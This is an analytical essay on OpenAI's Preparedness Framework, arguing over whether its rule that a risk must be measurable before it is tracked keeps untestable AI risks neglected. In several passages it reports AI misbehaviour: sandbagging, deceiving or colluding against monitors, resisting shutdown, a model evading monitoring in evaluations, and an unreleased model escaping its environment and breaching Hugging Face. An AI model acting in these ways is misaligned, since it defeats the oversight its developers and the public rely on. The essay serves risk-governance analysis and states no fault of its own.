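# Measurability requirements and the neglect of AI risks that have no validated evaluation

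## How a safety framework decides which risks to track

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI company publishes about the severe dangers of its most capable ("frontier") models. In it, the company names the dangers it will assess, describes how capable a model would have to be to need stronger protection, and commits to the measures it will take if a model reaches that level. OpenAI published its framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also have frameworks.

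No company can test for every risk, so each needs criteria for choosing which ones to track. One of OpenAI's criteria is a measurability requirement, meaning that the company closely tracks a risk only if it can build or borrow a good test for it. Critics argue that this can keep a risk off the list indefinitely, because an untracked risk may attract little money and effort for testing, and without that work nobody develops the test it needs to be tracked. How much this matters depends on what tracking a risk entails.

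### From a danger to a test

The procedure starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm with an AI model, and by what steps. In one of OpenAI's threat models for biological weapons, a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, asks the model for help creating a known biological threat. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides making and using such a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

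A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as a proxy for the harm the model could enable. For the biological case, experts design tests of whether the model can supply sensitive information at each of the five stages, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can operate relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online. Many of these tests are automated so that the company can repeat them for each release, and it sets in advance the score that would count as a warning. When its reviewers want firmer evidence, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside specialists to get dangerous help from the model.

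An attacker would try to get around a model's refusals and would give the model the best supporting software. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best supporting software it has. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

The framework uses the score to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what they could have managed with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat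 without human intervention. These verbal definitions leave room for argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

### The five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, lists five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk must meet all five before OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, the company's term for a tracked risk. A tracked risk is one that a developer measures for each covered model and ties to thresholds and required safeguards.

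1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** "We can construct or adopt capability evaluations", OpenAI writes, "that measure capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm."
3. **Severe.** The area contains a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.
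4. **Net new.** Without frontier AI, using tools such as those of 2021, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Measurability is the odd one out here. Whether an engineered epidemic would kill thousands of people, and whether anyone could stop it in time, are questions about epidemics. Whether a test exists that follows the danger closely is a question about the state of a research field, and the answer can change without the danger changing at all. A risk could therefore be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still fail to qualify. (In its announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company describes Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations", which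 sounds stricter than being able to construct them.)

Using these criteria, OpenAI chose three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. AI self-improvement came from an older, broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI left the rest of that category untracked because it considered the threat models not yet mature enough. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities, explaining that much of the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely.

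OpenAI does not publish how each risk category fared on each criterion, so outsiders cannot always tell which criterion a risk failed. The nuclear category seems to have failed almost entirely on measurability, though OpenAI also mentions physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. Autonomy fell short because it lacked a threat model, and without one testers hardly know what to test.

### What tracking obliges OpenAI to do

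OpenAI maintains a threat model and thresholds for each Tracked Category. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, approves the threat model. Every covered model then goes through the automated tests before release. Covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and smaller updates that unexpectedly make a model much more capable.

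The advisory group receives the results in a written report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI asks the group to weigh all the evidence together, so test scores alone don't settle the question. If a model reaches the High threshold, the company may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For biological risks, these include security controls around the model and protections against misuse. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice.

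For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publicly disclosing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each Tracked Category, and its reasons for releasing the model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

OpenAI has left itself some discretion. Its leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. The company brings in outside evaluators only for releases that it believes warrant them. It may also relax its safeguards in a category if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival.

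Still, the obligations can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimated that such monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until stricter security was in place. Tracking was not the only cause, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the threshold gave the company a defined point at which to act, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated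 Astra its first Critical model.

### Research Categories

OpenAI uses the term Research Categories for risks that do not meet the criteria but still worry it enough to keep them in the document. These risks either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or pose no direct risk but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked one. OpenAI commits to developing their threat models further, advancing the science of measuring them and investing in rigorous evaluations, and sharing summaries of its findings publicly where feasible.

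Version 2 has five Research Categories, and OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each. Several of the categories concern misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

| Research Category | Ability in question | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a serious harm such as a cyberattack | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, a report on safeguards against misalignment |
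| Sandbagging | Behaving differently in tests than in real use, so that the results mislead | Test methods that overcome the behaviour, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Conversion to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging protections | If the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category, proof that the safeguards withstand the behaviour |
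| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone to create a radiological threat, or to develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Stronger safeguards, in consultation with the US government |

The three commitments do not require OpenAI to test each new model for these abilities. Some of the responses only work if OpenAI has already looked for the abilities, since it can hardly make its safeguards robust to a behaviour it has not discovered, but the framework sets no schedule for looking. The advisory group receives periodic reviews of the research and considers whether they justify a change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that it was unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure these abilities, and that the promise to publish results covered only Tracked Categories. It adds that Long-range Autonomy may be the ability that triggers the safeguards against misalignment, in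 which case protections for the Tracked Categories depend on measuring an ability that is not tracked.

An excluded risk is any risk that a framework does not track, so a Research Category is one kind. A company may handle other excluded risks under a separate policy, as OpenAI does with persuasion, or not mention them at all. Companies may still work on the risks they exclude. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. When version 2 came out, Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios, in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". But companies do not routinely test every covered model for an excluded risk against a threshold and publish the result.

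### How far the rule extends beyond OpenAI

OpenAI notes that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its five criteria but does not specify which ones it borrowed, so it is unclear whether measurability came from Meta or was OpenAI's own addition.

Other developers may not use OpenAI's test for deciding which risks to track. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies. It was published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and first proposed policies of this kind. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in testing, a timetable for evaluations, and oversight. These commitments govern what a developer does about a risk already on its list, so they do not show that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta uses OpenAI's test to add risks. METR also stresses that each policy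 takes its own approach.

OpenAI keeps a second list of risks, with different criteria for inclusion, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A risk does not have to be measurable to be included. One of the framework's four categories is harmful manipulation, although OpenAI admits that its approach to assessing it is at an early stage. OpenAI can therefore include a risk in a formal framework before it has a settled way to measure it, at least when the law is the reason for the framework.

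### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI may change the five criteria. On 18 August 2026 it said that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) both reported that a rewrite was under way. Both articles describe the document as dating mostly from 2023, but the criteria do not date from that year.

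OpenAI said the change was meant to connect monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It did not say how it would choose risks in future. The events behind the announcement are relevant to that choice, because a model that breaks out of its test environment is displaying something close to Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards, both Research Categories in version 2. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A new version might well promote one or both categories, but OpenAI has not promised this.

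OpenAI does not seem to have published the replacement by early November 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risk. It listed no new Preparedness Framework among its safety announcements between 7 October and 9 November. It was still rating models on the existing scale on 5 November, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On that evidence, the measurability criterion of April 2025 remained in force.

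## What it takes for a risk to be measurable

A company could interpret a measurability requirement in three ways. On the strict reading, a risk is measurable only if a validated evaluation already exists, meaning a test with evidence that its scores correspond to the real-world danger. On the practical reading, a risk is measurable if someone could build such a test with reasonable effort. On the loose reading, it is measurable if anyone could measure it given enough time, money and access.

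The choice of reading determines how easily a developer can leave a risk out. Under the strict reading, the developer only has to point out that no good test exists yet. Under the practical reading, it also has to argue that nobody could build one soon. Under the loose reading, it would have to argue that measurement is impossible, which is true of few risks.

### Which reading fits OpenAI's words

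OpenAI's phrase "can construct or adopt" fits the practical reading, since a company may be able to construct a test it has not yet built. But "mature evaluations," in OpenAI's announcement, suggests the strict reading.

The two documents are compatible if the framework gives the rule for choosing risks and the announcement only describes the three that OpenAI chose. A risk could then qualify before it had a test, as long as one was in prospect. Biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would already have had mature tests, though the rule didn't require it. Outsiders can partly check whether those tests were mature at the time.

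OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear weapons counts against the loose reading. Government scientists with access to classified information could presumably study that risk, so it is measurable in principle. "Can construct" seems to mean something like "OpenAI can construct with the access it has".

The practical reading is also difficult to apply, because someone has to estimate how hard a test would be to build before anyone has built it. Researchers who have worked on a danger for years can base this estimate on experience, but it is closer to a guess when work has hardly started. OpenAI also does not say how much effort it considers reasonable.

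All three readings require more than a test that produces a number. OpenAI wants evaluations of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for severe harm, so a test that tracks that potential poorly does not meet the criterion, however easy it is to run.

### Why a capability score is a proxy

A capability score covers only the beginning of the process that leads to harm. Suppose a model correctly answers questions about growing a virus. For those answers to contribute to an attack, a malicious person must think to ask the right questions, notice when an answer is wrong, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work by hand and release a working weapon.

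Researchers use two ideas from measurement theory to judge such a proxy. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that construct validity is whether a score is a defensible stand-in for the real phenomenon of interest. Predictive validity is whether scores forecast an outcome that matters. A written driving exam, for example, has good construct validity as a measure of whether people know the rules of the road, but it has good predictive validity for accidents only if people with higher marks later have fewer of them.

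Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which designers first turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts and then turn the model's answers into a number. A thermometer's scale is tied to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water, but only 38% of the benchmarks ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard. About 68% rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer, although people often use AI systems over many steps. The reviewers also note that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

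The review covers benchmarks for bias, toxic language, resistance to manipulation and other matters, so its percentages do not describe the tests OpenAI uses for tracked risks. Yu and colleagues also consider safety harder to define for a test than abilities such as solving Olympiad mathematics problems. A test of laboratory knowledge is more like a mathematics test. It may measure knowledge quite well, but the inference from knowledge to harm is weaker.

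OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which means few false alarms and few misses. To calculate either rate, testers would need to compare the test results with models already known to be above or below the danger level. They have no such models for catastrophic harms. OpenAI notes that some of the harms it wants to prevent have never happened, and nobody would allow one to happen to check a test.

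Researchers therefore have to validate their tests against something closer to the harm than a quiz but short of a disaster. OpenAI's "deep dives" are meant to validate its automated tests in this way. In biology, one large experiment now indicates how valid the proxies are.

### Biology: strong scores and struggling novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment, a randomised controlled trial, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

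Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and had them pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers registered their design and main outcome before the work began.

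The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

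Other results were more favourable to the AI group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and the difference there narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead in 21. They then combined the data in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped these novices modestly, but the trial does not rule out that it made no difference.

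This is a problem for question-and-answer tests. The researchers chose the models because they scored well on biology benchmarks, and the leading models already outperformed experts on several of these. If higher scores directly meant more help for novices, the AI group should have done much better. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% without it.

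Hong and colleagues point out that many of the benchmarks consist of expert-written questions in technical language, yet people often use the scores to judge how useful a model would be to a novice. Unlike experts, novices often can't phrase a precise question or spot a faulty answer. In the DNA task, the models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants with AI requested the correct materials about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

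The trial does not prove that the benchmarks lack predictive validity. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the researchers had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also compared strong models with no model, so they could not show whether novices do better with a model that scores 80% than with one that scores 40%. A developer would need to know this before using a score to place a model above or below a threshold.

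The result also does not show that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since better models, more practised users or automated laboratory equipment could change the result. They also simplified some tasks and left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, was already six months old when the paper appeared, so this kind of validation can easily arrive after a developer has moved on to its next model.

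The trial comes unusually close to measuring the meaningful help to novices that defines OpenAI's High threshold for biology. But even a perfect version would not show whether a model had reached the threshold, because OpenAI does not say how much help counts as "meaningful". A factor of 1.42 might or might not be enough. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on this either.

### Cybersecurity: testing the dangerous act itself

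In cybersecurity, testers can watch a model do nearly what they fear. One of OpenAI's two conditions for the Critical threshold is that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra found such flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to break out of the browser's protected area and run commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary account full control.

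These tests have much better construct validity than a quiz about hacking because they measure almost directly the capability that OpenAI wants to detect. An attack that works on a copy of a real browser will probably work on the same browser elsewhere until someone fixes the flaw, whereas a novice with a good answer may still fail in the laboratory. Some uncertainty remains because a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, and the damage from a real attack would depend on how fast defenders responded.

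OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra without waiting for a conclusive result. It based its August warning on expert assessments as well as internal evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company therefore relied partly on judgement even in its best-measured category.

### AI self-improvement: a threshold without an obvious test

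AI self-improvement, the third Tracked Category, is the hardest to fit under a strict reading of the measurability requirement. A model reaches High in this category when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline.

The convenient way to test this is to give a model research and programming tasks and score the results. This measures what the model can do by itself, but the threshold concerns what it does for a whole company. The biology trial is a reason not to infer one from the other, although OpenAI's researchers are experts and would probably use a model better than novices do.

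A more direct validation would be an experiment on OpenAI's own staff. The company could randomly give some researchers the model, give others a human engineer, have a control group work with the tools of 2024, and compare how much each group achieved. In practice this would run into several problems:

- Research has no agreed unit of output. Counting lines of code or finished experiments would reward activity, and an important idea might take years to prove its worth.
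- The 2024 baseline is receding. Researchers have changed how they work since then, and someone who joined in 2026 has no 2024 baseline at OpenAI at all.
- The threshold refers to *every* researcher having an assistant. If they all had one, they might compete for the same computing power to run their experiments, so the gain for the company could be smaller than a trial on a few teams would suggest.

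Many developers compare a new model with their previous one or with a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that these moving baselines can let total risk rise unnoticed. OpenAI avoids this by keeping its baseline fixed at 2024, but the comparison gets harder to make each year.

One of OpenAI's signs for the Critical threshold is more observable. A generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace would last for several months. This would measure acceleration directly instead of through a proxy, provided people could agree on what counts as a generation. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, which is a serious drawback because the company would confirm the acceleration only after months of it. The alternative sign, a superhuman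 research-scientist agent, would come earlier but again requires a test of what such an agent can do.

It is easier to recognize when AI gives no help with AI research, or does all of it autonomously, than to judge the levels in between. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. People inside the company can check that claim by seeing whether humans still direct the research. The High threshold lies somewhere between the two extremes, so finding it requires measuring how much AI contributes.

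Even a perfect measurement of High would reveal little about the eventual harm. OpenAI treats the level as a sign that acceleration may be beginning, and worries that a later, faster phase would move too quickly for human oversight to keep up. It describes the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with consequences that are hard to predict. This is consistent with its claim that it can measure the capability, but hard to reconcile with a requirement that the capability closely track the potential for harm.

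### Do the tracked risks pass the strict reading?

Cybersecurity comes closest to having validated evaluations, because testers can observe the dangerous act on real software. Biology has many tests and a credible way to validate them, but the best public trial so far found a gap between models' test scores and the practical help they gave. For AI self-improvement, it is unclear what a validation study would look like. If OpenAI required validated evaluations before tracking a risk, it would probably have to drop self-improvement, and arguably biology too.

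All three also rest on the assumption that a model is showing its full ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary testing, but they do make a low score harder to interpret. This behaviour, called sandbagging, is only a Research Category, so OpenAI does not track it, even though the validity of the tests for tracked risks depends partly on it.

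The practical reading therefore describes OpenAI's conduct better than the phrase "mature evaluations" does. The company tracks some risks with tests that it considers good enough to act on, and tries to improve those tests as it uses them. This seems sensible, given how serious the risks are. But then the lack of a validated test cannot by itself explain why OpenAI leaves another risk untracked. OpenAI would have to show that the other risk is harder to test than self-improvement, or that it fails a different criterion.

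### Harms that a model's performance does not reveal

Better tests of a model would not be enough to measure some risks, because the size of the harm depends mainly on how people use the model. Suppose a welfare office screens applications with a model that wrongly rejects 2% of valid claims. If the office handles 1,000 valid claims and an official reviews every rejection, perhaps nobody loses any money. If a national system uses the same model, with the same test score, to handle ten million valid claims and reject people automatically, 200,000 people lose support they are entitled to, and whether they get it back depends on the appeals process.

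In a related calculation, Yu and colleagues combine a model's failure rate on a benchmark with an estimate of how often the risky situation comes up in real use. They find that systems with similar scores can differ roughly tenfold in the risk they pose once deployed. In the Astra system card, OpenAI similarly says that its evaluations of how the model treats users under 18 focus on difficult cases, and that readers should not take them as estimates of how often failures occur in normal use.

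Older industries usually define their limits by the harm itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these thresholds capture whether a harm is possible but often leave out outside factors, such as how many people are trying to cause it. They conclude that criteria centred on capabilities are poorly suited to risks that do not show up in a model's performance alone, such as those to fundamental rights.

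This limit applies to biology too, where the danger from a capable model depends on how many people want to build a weapon and how easily they can buy the materials. But lack of skill plausibly stops many of them, so testing whether a model supplies that skill is informative. With the welfare office, the model has had the necessary ability all along, and the harm changes with the number of offices that use it and the protections they keep in place. A capability evaluation could return the same score every year while the harm grew.

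Researchers can still study such risks by observing how people use a system, collecting reports of incidents, examining the institutions that adopt it or simulating many AI agents interacting. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to model harms such as discrimination and economic disruption and to set thresholds for them. They also cite work arguing that such harms are difficult to translate into the terms of risk management. Others propose that members of the public or panels of affected groups help set the thresholds.

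But OpenAI's criterion requires *capability evaluations*. Taken literally, it would exclude a risk that researchers could measure well from usage data if no test of the model's abilities closely tracked the harm. This may matter little for a single wrongful rejection or biased hiring decision, which falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm anyway. It matters more for a harm that is small in each case but reaches enough people to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a harm could meet OpenAI's standard of severity and still fail the measurability criterion.

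## The argument that the requirement sustains itself

If better tests reliably brought excluded risks onto the list, a measurability requirement would cost some years of delay and little else. Critics worry that exclusion itself stops anyone from building the better tests. Spelled out, the worry rests on four premises:

1. A developer tracks a risk only if a validated evaluation for it exists.
2. Tracking a risk draws evaluation investment, meaning money, staff, computing power and access to models for building and validating tests.
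3. Nobody can produce a validated evaluation without that investment.
4. No other source supplies enough of it for the risks that developers leave out.

If all four hold, a risk with no validated evaluation today will not get one and will stay excluded however dangerous it becomes.

Excluded risks could go unmeasured even if tracking a risk did not attract investment in tests for it. If money for tests were short everywhere, these risks would still go unmeasured, and dropping the requirement would not help. The requirement causes the lack of tests only if tracking those risks would have attracted the funding to develop them.

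### A loop in events

A developer leaves a risk off its list because there is no test for it, so few people work on a test, and the next year the developer leaves the risk off again for the same reason. This circle is one of cause and effect. A developer that says "we don't track this risk because we can't measure it" is not assuming its own conclusion, since anyone can check whether a test exists. Young people meet the same problem when every job requires experience. Each employer may have a sensible reason to turn them down, but they still can't get started.

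Whether the argument is correct depends on whether each cause has the effect that the premises describe, so nobody can refute it by finding a fallacy in it or prove it by accusing a developer of one.

The circle also differs from the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easy to look, which is named after a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. In PhilTech Talks' *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a philosopher applies the idea to tests that ask a language model how it would behave in an imagined situation. He argues that the answers are unlikely to represent what an AI agent built on the same model would do when it could really act. His objection is about construct validity, and it could apply as easily to a tracked risk as to an excluded one.

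The drunk man's search under the lamp doesn't make the park any darker, but in the measurability circle, neglecting a risk makes it harder to measure. Tests for a risk improve when people work on it and decay when they don't. The man could correct his mistake by walking to the park, but a developer that turned to an excluded risk would find no good test and would have to pay for one. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes both patterns in government policy, where hard-to-study harms get overlooked and demands for evidence can make evidence harder to gather.

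A closer parallel is a well-known birdwatching story. People came to see a rare bird at a roadside picnic table near Patagonia, Arizona, and found other rare birds there, which attracted more birdwatchers, who found still more. The site may have been no better than its neighbours. But researchers at Oregon State University compared the periods around rare-bird events with a baseline and found no significant difference in rare-bird finds, so a plausible story about feedback can still be wrong.

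### Does the test have to come first?

OpenAI's list of tracked risks is the best evidence against the premise that developers track only risks with validated evaluations. The list includes AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks without a validated evaluation, and the company's written rule does not require one. The premise would be true if OpenAI required new risks to have the "mature evaluations" it described for the three it already tracks.

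In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". He thinks a developer should track and evaluate risks long before they become problems, and he worries that OpenAI's approach postpones this work until too late. His criticism holds on either reading, though it is stronger if OpenAI waits for a finished test.

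Other approaches to risk do not make a metric a precondition. The AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, includes a provision on tracking risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or have no metrics yet. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) reproduces the provision in an appendix. Organisations need only *consider* ways of tracking such risks, but the provision makes tracking a risk without a metric a recognised option.

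OpenAI's handling of Astra is a weaker counterexample than it seems. The company tightened its controls before its tests were conclusive, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had done the same in 2025 when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. But cybersecurity and biology were both already on the list, so OpenAI's willingness to act before it knew how dangerous a model was does not show that it would add a new risk before it had a test.

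Many exclusions also have little to do with tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), existing frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. A fake sexual image can do terrible harm to the person it depicts, but it falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so even a perfect test would not get that risk tracked. The argument applies only to risks that would qualify for tracking if someone built the test. Among the risks OpenAI excludes, nuclear weapons are probably the clearest candidate.

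### Tracking and investment may share a cause

OpenAI writes that it invests "deeply" in evaluations that indicate whether a model has reached a threshold in a Tracked Category. This fits the premise that tracking draws investment, but an earlier worry about biological weapons may explain both why biology is a Tracked Category and why the tests were funded. In that case, much of the work would continue if OpenAI stopped tracking biology, and adding some other risk to the list would attract little new money.

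Separating the two explanations would require knowing how spending changed when a risk joined or left the list for reasons unrelated to how worried people were. Observing that tracked risks have more tests than excluded ones would not be enough.

Tracking could plausibly have an effect of its own. Each release has to wait for the automated tests in the Tracked Categories, so when a test stops working, staff have a deadline for dealing with it. OpenAI also promises to invest in evaluations for its Research Categories, but no release waits for them, so that work is easier to put off when staff are busy.

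However, the deadline only guarantees that somebody runs a test. A developer could give the same questions to one model after another and spend nothing on checking whether the scores still mean anything. Tracking would then attract plenty of spending, but little of it would go toward the work that a validated evaluation needs.

### Some tests may be out of reach at any price

The argument assumes that excluded risks lack validated evaluations because they lack investment. For some of them, money may not be what is missing.

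In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations face fundamental limits within the current paradigm. They think evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but cannot establish upper bounds, reliably forecast the abilities of future models or robustly assess the risks from autonomous AI systems.

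A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test could not carry out the dangerous task either. When the danger is a human attacker, specialists know many of the routes to a weapon and can test the steps those routes share. This is harder with an autonomous system because it might take a route no specialist had thought of, in which case its failure on the test would prove very little.

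If Barnett and Thiergart are right, this is a serious problem for applying the argument to Undermining Safeguards or Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. These risks might lack a validated evaluation even after years of generous funding. Their exclusion would persist because the science is hard, and putting them on the list would not change that. (It might still be worth tracking them in some other way.)

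The same paper supports the premise for some kinds of misuse. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can assess certain misuse risks "given sufficient effort", so a lack of effort could keep those risks unmeasured. The effort required can be large. Even the randomised biology trial, with its eight weeks of laboratory work, did not settle whether AI helped. Writing a set of biology questions takes much less effort, but it leaves out the validation.

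Classified information also makes it harder to evaluate the risk of AI misuse involving nuclear weapons. The missing investment is mostly access to that information, which a larger budget would not provide but a partnership with government scientists might.

Work on tracked risks may also benefit some excluded ones. A test of whether a model can plan and carry out a long cyberattack gives some evidence about Long-range Autonomy as well as hacking. The more tests overlap in this way, the less an excluded risk depends on separate investment.

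### Other people can build the test

OpenAI's criterion allows it to *adopt* a test, so the company doesn't have to build one. A university, a foundation, a government institute or a rival developer that tracks the risk could build one. Researchers released RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication, around the time OpenAI moved that ability off its tracked list, as thezvi mentions in arguing against the move.

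The premise that no other source supplies enough funding is the most vulnerable of the four, because a single generous funder could make it false.

Outsiders do face an obstacle that money alone does not solve. They may need the version of the model that almost never refuses, and they need access before release to give timely warnings. OpenAI controls both and can grant them. The outside assessors it admitted in November 2026 receive model checkpoints and source code where an evaluation requires them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, none of which is a Tracked Category.

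Risks that nobody has identified are in a worse position, because a foundation can hardly commission a test for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' policies, gives most of them scores near zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. OpenAI's first framework treated "unknown unknowns" as a category of threat. As thezvi complains, the company now deals with them by revising the framework once they become known.

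### A model with invented numbers

Investment and validation both come in degrees, though the premises refer only to "enough" investment and to evaluations that either are or are not validated. A small model can show how much investment is enough and when a risk gets stuck without a validated evaluation. **All the numbers below are invented for illustration** and do not estimate the cost of testing any real risk.

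Let *v* be the validity of the best available test for a risk, from 0 (the score says nothing about the danger) to 1 (the score follows it perfectly). Each year, investment raises validity and ageing lowers it:

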